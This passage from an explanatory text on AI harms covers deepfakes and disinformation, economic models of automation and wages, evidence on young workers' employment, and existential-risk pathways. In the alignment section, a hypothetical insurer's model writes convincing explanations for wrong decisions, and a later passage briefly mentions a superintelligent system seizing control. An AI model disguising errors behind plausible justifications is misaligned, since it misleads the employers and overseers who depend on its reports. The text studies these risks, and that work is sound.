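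Companies could reduce both kinds of mistake by having chatbots warn users when reliable information is scarce. Blocking known propaganda sites seems less promising on its own. When GDI blocked 191 of them, they almost vanished from Claude's search results, but Claude's answers agreed with the false claims about as often as before.

The liar's dividend is partly a structural harm. A politician who dismisses a real recording as fake does so on purpose, but the excuse is plausible because thousands of people have created doubt by making fakes for different reasons, including jokes and advertisements. No single company can remove that doubt by improving its own model. Reliable ways to prove where a recording came from could protect real evidence as well as expose fakes. California now requires companies to attach information about the origin of images their AI generates and to offer free detection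 tools. When the Brennan Center repeated its test after the law took effect, the chatbots still failed to spot AI-generated images.

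## Why automating tasks may or may not cause unemployment

AI can also harm people by doing their work. Suppose an insurer with 100 claims clerks buys a model that can read claim forms. People might say that the model is taking the clerks' jobs, but they could mean any of several things:

- Displacement is the transfer of a task from workers to machines, whether or not anyone ends up jobless.
- Job loss happens when an employer ends someone's job.
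- Unemployment means having no work while looking for it.
- A falling labour share means that a smaller part of total income goes to workers as pay, and more goes to the owners of companies, machines and land.

Displacement, job loss, unemployment and a falling labour share can each happen without the others. If an insurer uses a model to read claim forms and its clerks spend the time saved phoning claimants, at the same pay, the clerks are displaced from a task but nobody loses a job. If the insurer sacks a clerk for lateness and she starts at another firm the next day, she has lost a job without displacement or unemployment. A school-leaver who can't find clerical work because the insurer has no vacancies is unemployed, though nobody has lost a job. And if the insurer raises its prices, so that its income after other costs grows from $10 million to $12 million while total pay stays at $6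 million, the labour share falls from 60% to 50% although every clerk does the same work as before.

Counting layoffs can miss part of the harm. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that unemployment had risen more in occupations exposed to AI because people were taking longer to find jobs, rather than losing them faster.

### The task model

Economists often study automation by treating production as a set of tasks, each of which goes to a worker or a machine. In the version that Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, use, automation affects workers in three ways:

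1. **Displacement effect.** Machines take over some tasks, which reduces the demand for labour.
2. **Productivity effect.** Output becomes cheaper, so people buy more of it or have money left for other things. This raises the demand for workers in tasks that machines can't do.
3. **Reinstatement effect.** New tasks appear in which people have an advantage over machines. This raises both the demand for labour and the labour share.

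The productivity effect depends on how much money automation saves. If a clerk costs the insurer $30 per claim, software that costs $29 per claim displaces her just as fully as software that costs $1. But the $29 software saves only a dollar per claim, so the insurer can barely lower its prices. Automation that saves little can therefore be worse for workers than automation that saves a lot.

New tasks for workers don't always appear as fast as machines take over old ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed the slower growth of employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement of workers, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker reinstatement of workers in new tasks and slower productivity growth.

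### The arithmetic of one occupation

Suppose AI makes each translator g times as productive. If labour is the only cost and prices fall in step, a translated page now costs 1/g of the old price. How much more translation people buy depends on the elasticity of demand, ε, which measures how strongly demand responds to price. If ε is constant, the number of pages sold grows by a factor of g^ε. Since each translator now produces g times as many pages, the number of translators changes by a factor of:

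g^ε / g = g^(ε−1)

The table shows what happens to 1,000 translators when their productivity doubles (g = 2).

| Elasticity of demand (ε) | Pages sold | Translators needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% more | 707 (29% fewer) |
| 1 | Twice as many | 1,000 (no change) |
| 1.5 | 183% more | 1,414 (41% more) |

The elasticity of demand can change as prices fall. A company that used to translate only its contracts may start translating its manuals too, but once it has translated everything it owns, a lower price makes little difference. Employment in an occupation could therefore grow at first and shrink later. If automation doubles each translator's output but agencies keep the savings as profit instead of cutting prices, sales don't grow and half the translators are no longer needed.

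Even when the occupation shrinks, the formula doesn't give the number of unemployed translators, because some will find other work. With an elasticity of 0.5, customers also spend 29% less on translation and can spend the savings on something else. That spending creates jobs as long as people, not machines, produce what the customers buy instead.

### The argument for lasting unemployment

Some people expect AI to break this pattern of recovery. Their argument has three premises:

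1. AI will be able to do nearly every task that people do for pay.
2. It will do these tasks for less than a person needs to live on.
3. It will also take most of the new tasks that appear.

If employers use AI wherever it is cheaper, most people will be unable to earn a living by working. Official statistics might not count all of them as unemployed, because someone who works for a dollar an hour has a job, and the statistics usually exclude people who have given up looking for one.

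### Can AI do nearly every task?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how much freelance computer work AI can do on its own. It uses 240 projects that professionals had already completed, including animations, building designs and data visualisations. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours. An AI agent receives the brief and the files, and three evaluators decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's.

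In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or six. By November 2026 the best was Claude Fable 5.2, which succeeded on 41.3%, or about 99, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%.

The index leaves out physical work, teamwork and jobs that require talking to the client, such as tutoring, so even a score of 100% would not show that AI could do nearly everything. The tasks that remain may also become more valuable. If AI can design a house in a minute but bricklayers still need months to build it, demand for bricklayers could rise. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes Jones and Tonetti's finding that automation leads to explosive growth only if it removes all such "weak links".

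Physical tasks are a likely bottleneck to automation. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues that controlling a robot can take so much computation that people may keep some physical work for a long time, perhaps forever. But this protection may be weakening. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on one simulated robotics test, up from 27.6% for the previous version.

### How much work has to remain

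*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models what happens to wages as AI approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as the ability to perform all the tasks humans can. Everyone in the model has work, so a lack of demand for labour appears as lower wages rather than unemployment.

In tasks that machines can do, the model treats one unit of capital, such as computers or robots, as equal to one unit of labour. Workers earn more than the machines as long as:

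Share of tasks that machines can do < K / (K + L)

Here K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. Above this threshold, so few tasks need a human that some workers have to compete with machines, and wages fall to the cost of using a machine. The threshold is half of all tasks if there is as much capital as labour, and 10/11, or about 91%, if there is ten times as much.

Wages can fall suddenly near the threshold. In one example with ten times as much capital as labour, wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then drop by about 85%. A long period of rising wages is therefore weak evidence that further automation will be safe for workers.

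More capital raises the threshold, so wages depend on a race between automation and investment. Korinek and Suh simulated four versions of it.

| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | An extra 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They keep growing, roughly in line with output |
| AGI in 20 years | Every task after 20 years | They grow slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
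| AGI in five years | Every task after five years | They collapse after about three years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks within a few years, but never all | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

These scenarios are illustrations, not forecasts, and their timing depends on the numbers Korinek and Suh chose. The last scenario shows that wages can collapse before AI can do everything, and that the collapse need not be permanent, though nine years is a long time to live on those wages.

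### Will AI cost less than a living wage?

Software is easy to copy, but running it takes computing power (compute), and compute used for one task isn't available for another. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Noah Smith uses this limit to object to the claim that automating tasks will cause unemployment. Suppose some amount of compute can produce $1,000 of value by seeing a patient or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering, while a human doctor produces $200 by seeing the same patient. The AI is the better doctor, but having it see the patient means giving up $2,000 of engineering, so it makes sense to leave the patient to the human. Economists say the human has a comparative advantage in medicine, because she gives up less by doing it.

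People could still have useful work, but it might not pay well. Suppose a doctor charges $200 for an appointment, and an AI could do the same work with a fifth of its compute. If that fifth could earn $400 in engineering, the doctor is cheaper and keeps her job. But if compute became so plentiful that the AI's full amount earned only $100 in any use, a fifth of it would cost $20, and nobody would pay the doctor more than that for the appointment.

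Smith replies that AI would make society richer, which would raise demand for compute as well as supply. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a more mixed conclusion. In his model, AI eventually does all the work that economic growth depends on, and the value of a unit of compute then becomes constant. Wages level off too, because nobody pays a worker more than the cost of the compute that could replace her. Labour's share of income falls towards zero as the rest of the economy grows.

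Restrepo argues that total wages end up no lower than before AGI, although some workers earn less. Workers could in principle move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce, and in an efficient economy they would already be doing so if it earned them more. The argument assumes that labour and compute are the only scarce resources. If production in the zone also needs land and energy, workers there would have to outbid the AI economy for them.

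Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, thinks that this is how wages could collapse. AGI would act like a huge increase in the number of workers, all needing a limited supply of resources such as land. He uses a standard formula for output:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, where a + b + c = 1

A is the level of technology, L is labour (including AI workers), K is capital and W is land. If labour and capital both grow n-fold while land and technology stay the same, wages change by a factor of n^(−c). With c = 0.1, a thousandfold increase would halve wages. Better technology could offset this, and Barnett thinks it may do so for many years, but he expects innovation to slow as it approaches physical limits. He guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

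Smith accepts part of this. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but they lost their place in cities because people had better uses for the land and care that horses needed. He therefore favours limits on how much land and energy data centres can use. The dispute depends on how scarce these resources become and whether governments reserve enough of them for people, so comparative advantage alone doesn't settle it.

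### Will AI take the new tasks too?

New occupations have helped people earn more despite automation. Smith points out that digital media marketing wasn't a job in 1950, and that the median American earned about 50% more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation.

Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs mostly combine old abilities in new ways. Prompt engineering, the work of writing instructions for AI, was a new job, but it consists of choosing a goal, writing, reading the result and judging it. An AI that could already do each of these could do the whole job as soon as the job appeared. Mazeika and colleagues make a similar point by contrasting AI with the electronic calculator, which replaced people who did sums for a living but couldn't do the jobs they took next.

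People may still prefer a human for some services. Korinek and Suh call jobs that society reserves for humans, such as priest and judge, "nostalgic jobs". They find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds sport, entertainment and companionship, but warns that nothing guarantees enough of these jobs for everyone who wants one.

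Restrepo doubts that people's preference for human workers is strong. He asks whether you would insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the best in the world, knew you perfectly and was always available. His argument is more convincing for medicine, where patients mainly want to get better, than for sport. A faster robot wouldn't replace a sprinter, because the audience wants to watch a person run.

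Services performed by people wouldn't have to make up most of the economy for total wages to rise. If they were the only source of wages, the labour share would equal the share of income people spent on them. Suppose wages are now 60% of income. If the economy grew twentyfold and people spent 5% of their income on these services, total wages would be two-thirds higher than today, though a few stars might earn most of them.

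### From capability to adoption

The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, but according to *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026), there was no wave of AI layoffs that year. Both can be true because the index measures whether AI can do a project when given the brief, not whether clients use AI instead of a freelancer.

A client who tried to automate these projects would still get unacceptable work on most of them, and wouldn't know in advance which ones. Evaluators took about 11 minutes per project on average to check the work, but they had the professional's version to compare it with. A client wouldn't, so checking might take longer. Employers also have to reorganise work around a new tool, and sceptics whom Lichtenberg cites think bosses keep people for reasons that have little to do with output.

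Companies may also delay automation layoffs until a recession. Goldman Sachs forecast that AI could displace one in 11 workers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*), and the bank's Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. If they do so again, a year with few layoffs is weak evidence that there will be few in the next recession.

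Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, expects the overall change to take years and probably decades, with some occupations disrupted rapidly. He is reasonably confident that AI won't cause mass unemployment on the scale of 2009–13 that lasts longer than it did then. He also asks what all the extra output would be for, which people who predict rapid growth and mass unemployment often don't explain.

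Slow adoption can affect wages as well as delay job losses, though it doesn't refute the argument for lasting unemployment. In Korinek and Suh's model, slower automation gives investment time to keep up, which can raise wages, but society gives up a growing part of the output it could have had. Restrepo finds that the effect on workers also depends on the cause of the delay. If compute is scarce, workers can move gradually to other tasks. If compute is plentiful but automation requires a better algorithm, the arrival of that algorithm can suddenly cut an occupation's wages.

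### Why reliable AI displaces more people

AI could cause unemployment even if it is aligned in the narrow sense. The more reliably it does what employers want, the more human work it can replace.

Unreliable AI can protect jobs. Mazeika and colleagues found that 36% of the 2025 agents' deliverables were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files. In some cases, the agent produced an eight-second video when the brief asked for eight minutes. Most of these were probably failures of ability rather than alignment, but either kind gives clients a reason to hire a freelancer instead, and fixing them makes freelancers easier to replace.

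An unaligned system can still cause job losses if its work looks better than it is. If an insurer's model learns to write convincing explanations for wrong decisions, the insurer might dismiss its clerks before it discovers the errors. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns of "counterfeit utility" from AI work that nobody has checked. Better alignment would prevent this kind of mistake. The insurer might rehire some clerks after discovering the errors, but it would have no such reason to do so if the model worked well.

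Remedies for the harm from automation mostly concern income and the pace of change. Barnett notes that people could live well on dividends, government payments or charity even if their wages fell below subsistence. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing what it earns. Such payments could replace lost wages, but not the political leverage workers have because others depend on their work.

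## What the employment data show so far

If AI is reducing the demand for workers, the effect should appear first in occupations whose tasks it can already do. Economists therefore rank occupations by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or is being used for, and compare changes in employment at the top and bottom of the ranking. In the US, employment of young workers in exposed occupations has fallen well behind that of other young workers since late 2022, while overall employment has kept growing. Economists disagree about how much of this gap AI has caused.

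### How to measure exposure

The most common measure comes from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who had GPT-4 rate the tasks that make up each occupation. A task scores 1 if a chatbot could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality, 0.5 if this would need extra software built on the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is roughly the average for its tasks. If a chatbot alone could halve the time for four of a claims clerk's ten tasks, and another two would need extra software, the occupation scores (4 + 2 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.5.

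This score reflects what AI could speed up, not whether employers use it. Faster work can also create jobs, depending on how much more customers buy. The Anthropic Economic Index is closer to actual practice because it tracks how often people use Claude for each occupation's tasks and whether they hand the task over or work on it with the model. But it covers only one company's models, and someone who asks Claude for help with a contract may not be a lawyer.

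Even a perfect measure of exposure wouldn't show what caused a change in employment, because exposed jobs differ from other jobs in many ways. They are mostly office jobs, and more of the workers have degrees. *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) found that about 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth. Anything that hurts those industries will look like an effect of AI. In early 2020, for example, almost three years before ChatGPT came out, job postings fell further in exposed occupations than in others.

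### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment at these firms grew by about 6% after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

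Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. By June 2026, young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% below the level it would have reached had it grown as it did in the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The same calculation gave 15% with data up to July 2025, so the gap has widened. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

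Almost half of the 19% comes from growth in other occupations, which exposed occupations might not have matched even without AI. The figure is therefore not the share of young people who lost their jobs.

Employers don't seem to be dismissing young workers more often. Young people became less likely to leave their jobs after 2022, and the drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in others. The gap opened because employers hired fewer young workers. Base pay changed little, although the payroll records leave out bonuses and shares.

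Young people's employment fell most in occupations where Claude's users tend to hand tasks over to the model, not in those where they tend to work with it. This is some evidence that AI caused the decline, since there is no obvious reason why a general slump in office work would follow that pattern.

### Earlier trends, education and the sample

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have measured the effect of AI, and they point out several weaknesses in their evidence. One is that exposed occupations were already on a different path. Among young workers, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, because office jobs survived the pandemic better. It then fell by about 30 points. By late 2022 the fall had reversed the earlier rise, but it continued for another 17 points, which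 a return to normal would not explain.

A second weakness is education. The table shows how the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations changes after adjusting for other differences between them. It covers workers aged 22 to 25 at firms with records since 2018.

| What the comparison allows for | Gap in employment growth, in percentage points | Approximate margin of error |
|---|---|---|
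| Nothing | 18 | 11 to 25 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 | 10 to 26 |
| Remote work | 15 | 6 to 24 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9 | −1 to 19 |
| All three | 8 | −3 to 19 |

Controlling for education halves the gap, and the remaining gap could be zero. Perhaps something else has hurt graduates, such as the disruption of their studies during the pandemic. But AI may also be best at the knowledge people learn from textbooks, in which case education is part of how AI affects jobs, and controlling for it hides some of the effect. The data are not enough to distinguish these explanations, so the true figure could lie between the two estimates or outside them.

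Remote work might reduce junior hiring because new staff are harder to train at a distance. In data from online profiles and job postings, Lambert and Schindler found that controlling for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and employment. Controlling for it makes much less difference in the ADP data.

The third weakness is that ADP's customers may not be typical. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 points, and possibly zero, in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They disagree most about education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in exposed occupations. Changes in how the Census Bureau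 weights its survey may explain some of the difference. The ADP sample also leaves out new firms, so a job would appear to be lost if a young accountant joined a start-up instead of a large company.

Government records of employers and their workers give more support to the ADP result. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, compared industries within each state and found that early-career employment in the most exposed fifth fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, again mainly because employers hired less. Employment in less exposed industries was stable. Tucker also found signs that the trends had begun to shift around the start of the pandemic, which is also a weakness of the ADP data.

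### The dispute over interest rates

Iscenko and Curto Millet, both economists at Google, think the early decline came too soon for AI to have caused it. Job postings in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT came out and just as the US central bank began raising interest rates sharply. By June 2023, almost half of the fall in young people's employment in software engineering and customer service had already happened. For AI to have caused that fall, companies would have needed to test ChatGPT, reorganise work around it and change their hiring within about six months. Even in late 2023, fewer than 10% of large businesses surveyed planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the next six months.

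Iscenko and Curto Millet also explain how a general hiring freeze could look as if it targeted junior jobs. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers of each age from 22 to 65, and nobody is hired or dismissed for a year. Everyone gets a year older and no new 22-year-olds join, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks from 400 to 300. The group aged 26 to 30 loses the 100 people who turn 31 but gains the 100 who turn 26. Employment therefore falls by 25% in the youngest group and not at all in the others. This weakens the argument that AI must be responsible because experienced workers were unaffected. They also found that postings for junior and senior roles in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel.

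The Stanford researchers replied in February 2026 with *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, which reported that occupations exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates than others. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. When the researchers compared workers within the same firms, which removes shocks that affect a whole firm, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024. They accept that factors other than AI probably explain at least part of the earlier fall.

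Their measure of sensitivity to interest rates is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected software companies. Tucker's analysis suggests that monetary policy could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment by mid-2025. Interest rates therefore plausibly explain some of the early fall, but they don't explain well why the gap kept widening after rates stopped rising and then came down. Ageing should distort the comparison less in occupations that don't require a degree, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap there.

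### Firms that use AI and firms that don't

A more direct test would compare employers that have adopted AI with similar employers that haven't. The ADP data don't identify the firms, so they can't be used for this comparison, but Danish records can. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links survey answers from 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024. The workers were in 11 exposed occupations, including software development, customer support and teaching.

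Workers who used chatbots earned more than those who didn't, by about 9% if their employer encouraged it and 4% if not, but records show they already earned more before ChatGPT existed. After its release, the two groups' earnings and hours changed almost identically, and the researchers could rule out an average effect larger than 2%. Even people who used chatbots every day, or who said they saved over an hour a day, had no clear change in earnings or hours.

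Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI also fell in Denmark, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't. This is probably the best evidence that the American gap is not simply an effect of AI.

The comparison could still miss some effects. If firms that haven't adopted AI hire fewer juniors because they expect to adopt it soon, they will look like the firms that have. Humlum and Vestergaard checked for wider effects and found that the exposed occupations' share of total hours and earnings in Denmark held steady at 20%. A bigger limitation is that the records stop two years after ChatGPT's release, when the decline in the American comparison within firms had only just become clear. They don't cover the much more capable agents of 2026.

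### New graduates in 2026

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used more recent data from the government's monthly household survey to study Americans aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer studying. Their unemployment rate is normally almost two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, so Fairlie and Wu compared June, July and August 2026 with earlier summers and found no spike. Unemployment among recent graduates also didn't rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees.

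Official unemployment generally counts only people who have looked for work in the past four weeks. When Fairlie and Wu added graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking, the rate was almost two percentage points higher, but it still hadn't risen significantly. In 2026, graduates' unemployment was somewhat related to how easily people could do an occupation's work from home, which is another reason to take that rival explanation seriously.

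Averages for all graduates can hide losses in particular majors. In *Graduating Into Disruption*, Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) measured each college major's exposure to AI by the jobs its graduates usually took before ChatGPT. If they had used people's current jobs, a programmer who ended up working in a shop would no longer have counted as exposed. According to the Census Bureau's summary of the paper, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% among the most exposed new graduates. Part of the loss in earnings came from graduates moving into lower-paying sectors.

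EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that an October analysis by Yale's Budget Lab found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment across the whole workforce. Changes in the mix of occupations hadn't clearly followed the arrival of AI either.

### How hiring can fall while unemployment stays flat

US unemployment was 4.1% in October 2026, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). In the New York Fed's figures from the previous December, it was 4.2% overall and 5.6% for recent graduates (Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026)). These figures don't necessarily contradict the ADP results.

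In November 2022, about 57% of the young workers in the ADP sample were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. The table applies the changes since then to 1,000 of these workers.

| Young workers in | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed occupations | 570 | 507 |
| Other occupations | 430 | 473 |
| All occupations | 1,000 | 980 |

Exposed occupations would have needed 627 young workers to keep pace with the others, 120 more than they have. Total employment in the age group fell by only 20, or 2%, because other occupations grew. Even if all 20 were looking for work, they would barely affect national unemployment, because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and 2% of a tenth of the workforce is 0.2%.

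Graduates who can't find the work they wanted may not count as unemployed. Someone who hoped to be an analyst might take a job in a café, stay at university or stop looking for a while. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that the share of recent graduates in jobs that don't require a degree has risen slightly over three years, though it is still lower than in 2017. The unemployment rate can therefore stay flat while some graduates start their careers in worse jobs.

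The hiring gap would raise unemployment more if other occupations stopped growing. Kaymak finds that unemployment has risen in exposed occupations because people take longer to find work. That may be an early sign of this effect, but the Yale and graduate data don't yet show it clearly.

### Layoffs that firms blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts US employers announce each month. The *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) puts the November 2026 total at 75,321, up 71% from October. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 of these cuts, more than 16 times as many as in October, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) from the Chinese financial site 中财网. From January to November, they blamed it for 142,393 cuts, or 21% of the total for those months.

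These numbers are small for an economy with roughly 160 million workers, and they are a poor measure of AI's effect on employment. A company that cuts jobs because it has too many staff or too few customers may prefer to tell investors that it is becoming more efficient. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom Fairlie and Wu quote, has called AI a convenient scapegoat for downsizing, although he invests in AI companies and so has a reason to deny that AI destroys jobs.

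The timing of company announcements also distorts the count of job cuts blamed on AI, which was only about 1,200 in October, according to a Goldman Sachs analysis described in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026). AI's capabilities didn't grow sixteenfold in a month, so the jump mostly reflects which companies happened to make announcements. Some of the announced plans also stretch over years. Procter & Gamble, for example, intends to cut 20–30% of its supply-chain staff by 2030 through automation, which may not involve language models.

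Employers blamed AI for 160% more job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026 than a year earlier, while Inland News Today reports that total announced cuts fell 41%. This could mean that AI is replacing more workers, that employers are more willing to blame it, or both. In Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Challenger and the data company Lightcast argue that a layoff plan must name the work AI changes, which is one way to separate real cases from excuses. For example, an insurer's clerks can dispute a statement that a model now reads 80% of its claim forms, but not one that mentions only "AI efficiencies."

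Layoff counts can also understate the effect of AI, because an employer may avoid mentioning it for fear of bad publicity.

### What happens to displaced workers

There is little direct evidence about people who have lost jobs to AI, partly because they are hard to identify. Evidence from earlier layoffs is discouraging. In 1993 Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found that long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who left struggling firms in the 1980s suffered lasting earnings losses of about 25% on average. Those workers often lost their jobs in a weak local economy, so people displaced in a growing one may do better.

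American graduates who enter the job market in a large recession have typically earned about 10% less in their first year, with most of the loss fading within seven years. The graduates most exposed to AI have seen a loss of similar size. Employers start hiring again after a recession, but those that have automated junior work may not.

Some workers seem to have gained. In Denmark, chatbot users were more likely than others to change occupation, and those who switched moved into better-paid occupations on average. Their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. People who change occupation by choice tend to do well anyway, so this isn't evidence that a dismissed clerk could also move into better-paid work.

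If AI is behind the fall in junior hiring, the harm is structural. A firm that leaves a trainee post empty dismisses nobody, and the applicant never learns that the post might have existed. The economist Claudia Sahm has asked where senior staff would come from if junior roles disappeared. Each firm has little reason to consider a later shortage of senior staff, because it could hope to hire people its rivals had trained.

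### What better data would look like

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal data would be frequent records of everyone's employment, including age and occupation. Such records would show whether young people missing from the payrolls of ADP's customers had found similar jobs elsewhere. To identify the cause, researchers would also need to know which employers use AI, for which tasks and since when.

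The rival explanations for the gap in junior hiring predict different patterns. If interest rates caused the gap, it should shrink as borrowing gets cheaper, whether or not a firm uses AI. If remote work caused it, junior hiring should recover at firms that bring staff back to the office. If AI caused it, hiring should fall after a firm adopts AI, mainly for the tasks the firm has automated, and fall again when a much better model arrives. Job postings would also help test these explanations, because they can show whether employers want fewer juniors or can't find suitable ones.

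However, firms choose when to adopt AI, and a firm that is already planning cuts may adopt it for that reason. A company introducing an AI tool to 200 offices over two years could avoid this problem by randomizing the order, and researchers could then compare hiring in the early and late offices. The late offices might still cut hiring in advance, so the company would have to let each office set its own hiring plans and keep each office's place in the order secret until the tool arrived there. The experiment would also miss jobs lost or gained at rival companies, so researchers would still need the complete employment records.

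## How the three harms could raise existential risk

A fall in junior hiring is not an existential catastrophe, and neither is a slanted news feed or a police database of faces. People who connect such harms with existential risk may be making any of three claims:

- **Risk factor:** The harm makes some other catastrophe more likely. For example, people who distrust health officials might refuse a vaccine during a pandemic.
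- **Accumulation:** Many harms together weaken society until it collapses, or until people permanently lose control of it.
- **Early sign:** The harm reveals a fault in how developers build AI, and the same fault would be fatal in a more powerful system.

Any of these could be true without the others, and they call for different remedies. Closing every social media company would stop feeds from making a pandemic worse, but other systems might still have the training fault seen in the feeds.

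*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of existential risk, which covers extinction and permanent dictatorship but not a disaster from which people eventually recover.

### Harms as risk factors

A war between great powers is the usual example of an existential risk factor. It might not end civilisation, but it could push governments to use nuclear weapons or build something worse.

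Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen trace several paths from the AI of 2022 to existential risk. In one, social media feeds promote divisive and misleading posts, which leave voters more polarised and less informed. Politicians become less willing to compromise, and legislatures struggle to pass laws against any serious threat. False information can also do damage more directly, when people refuse to quarantine in a pandemic or can't agree that the climate is changing. A shorter path leads from AI surveillance to a stable repressive regime, which would be an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition.

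*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes a path to existential risk that starts with unemployment. If automation makes a society more unequal, some people will try to overthrow its elite, and the unrest will leave the government less able to deal with other problems.

The argument about feeds has three premises:

1. AI noticeably damages the information that people share.
2. This damage makes society respond worse to threats.
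3. The worse response could turn a recoverable disaster into an existential one.

The evidence for the first premise is mixed. Switching people to X's ranked feed moved their policy views slightly but had no detectable effect on affective polarisation. But experiments like this compare individuals in a society that already has ranked feeds, so they can't measure how feeds have changed everyone at once, for example by changing what politicians say to get attention.

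The second premise is plausible, but AI can also improve the response to a threat, perhaps by helping to design a vaccine. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen say they aren't trying to estimate the net effect, so their paper shows how AI could raise existential risk, not that it does so overall.

The third premise is the most demanding. Suppose there is a 10% chance this century of a pandemic bad enough to threaten civilisation. Such a pandemic would have a 1% chance of causing a permanent collapse if people trust their sources of information, and a 2% chance if they don't. The damaged information system would then double the risk of a permanent collapse from a pandemic this century, but only from 0.1% to 0.2%. That increase of 0.1 percentage points is a hundredth of the 10% chance that Ord gives to an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI this century. A factor that worsens many threats at once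 would matter more.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen tentatively rank surveillance below tension between states, because tension affects five of their six sources of risk and surveillance affects only one. They call such conclusions highly uncertain, and counting the sources of risk each factor affects seems a poor way to rank them. A dictator can use a camera network directly, but a social media feed has to influence voters, then legislators, and then the response to a pandemic, and its effect could weaken at each step.

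### Harms that add up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" risks, such as a superintelligent system abruptly seizing control, from "accumulative" ones, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse.

Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and corporate resistance to taxes has prevented an adequate basic income. Convincing fakes have made people doubt everything they read, and democracies watch their citizens much as dictatorships do. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, distrust makes order harder to restore, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

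Bales calls a cluster of interacting harms like this a polycrisis. His argument has three premises: AI will cause several distinct harms, these harms will do much more damage together than separately, and their combined damage will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

For the second premise, he describes four ways one harm can make others harder to fix. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest. Repeated emergencies use up money and staff. Wealthy people can protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, so those with the most power to act have less reason to. And disinformation makes it harder to agree on what the problem is.

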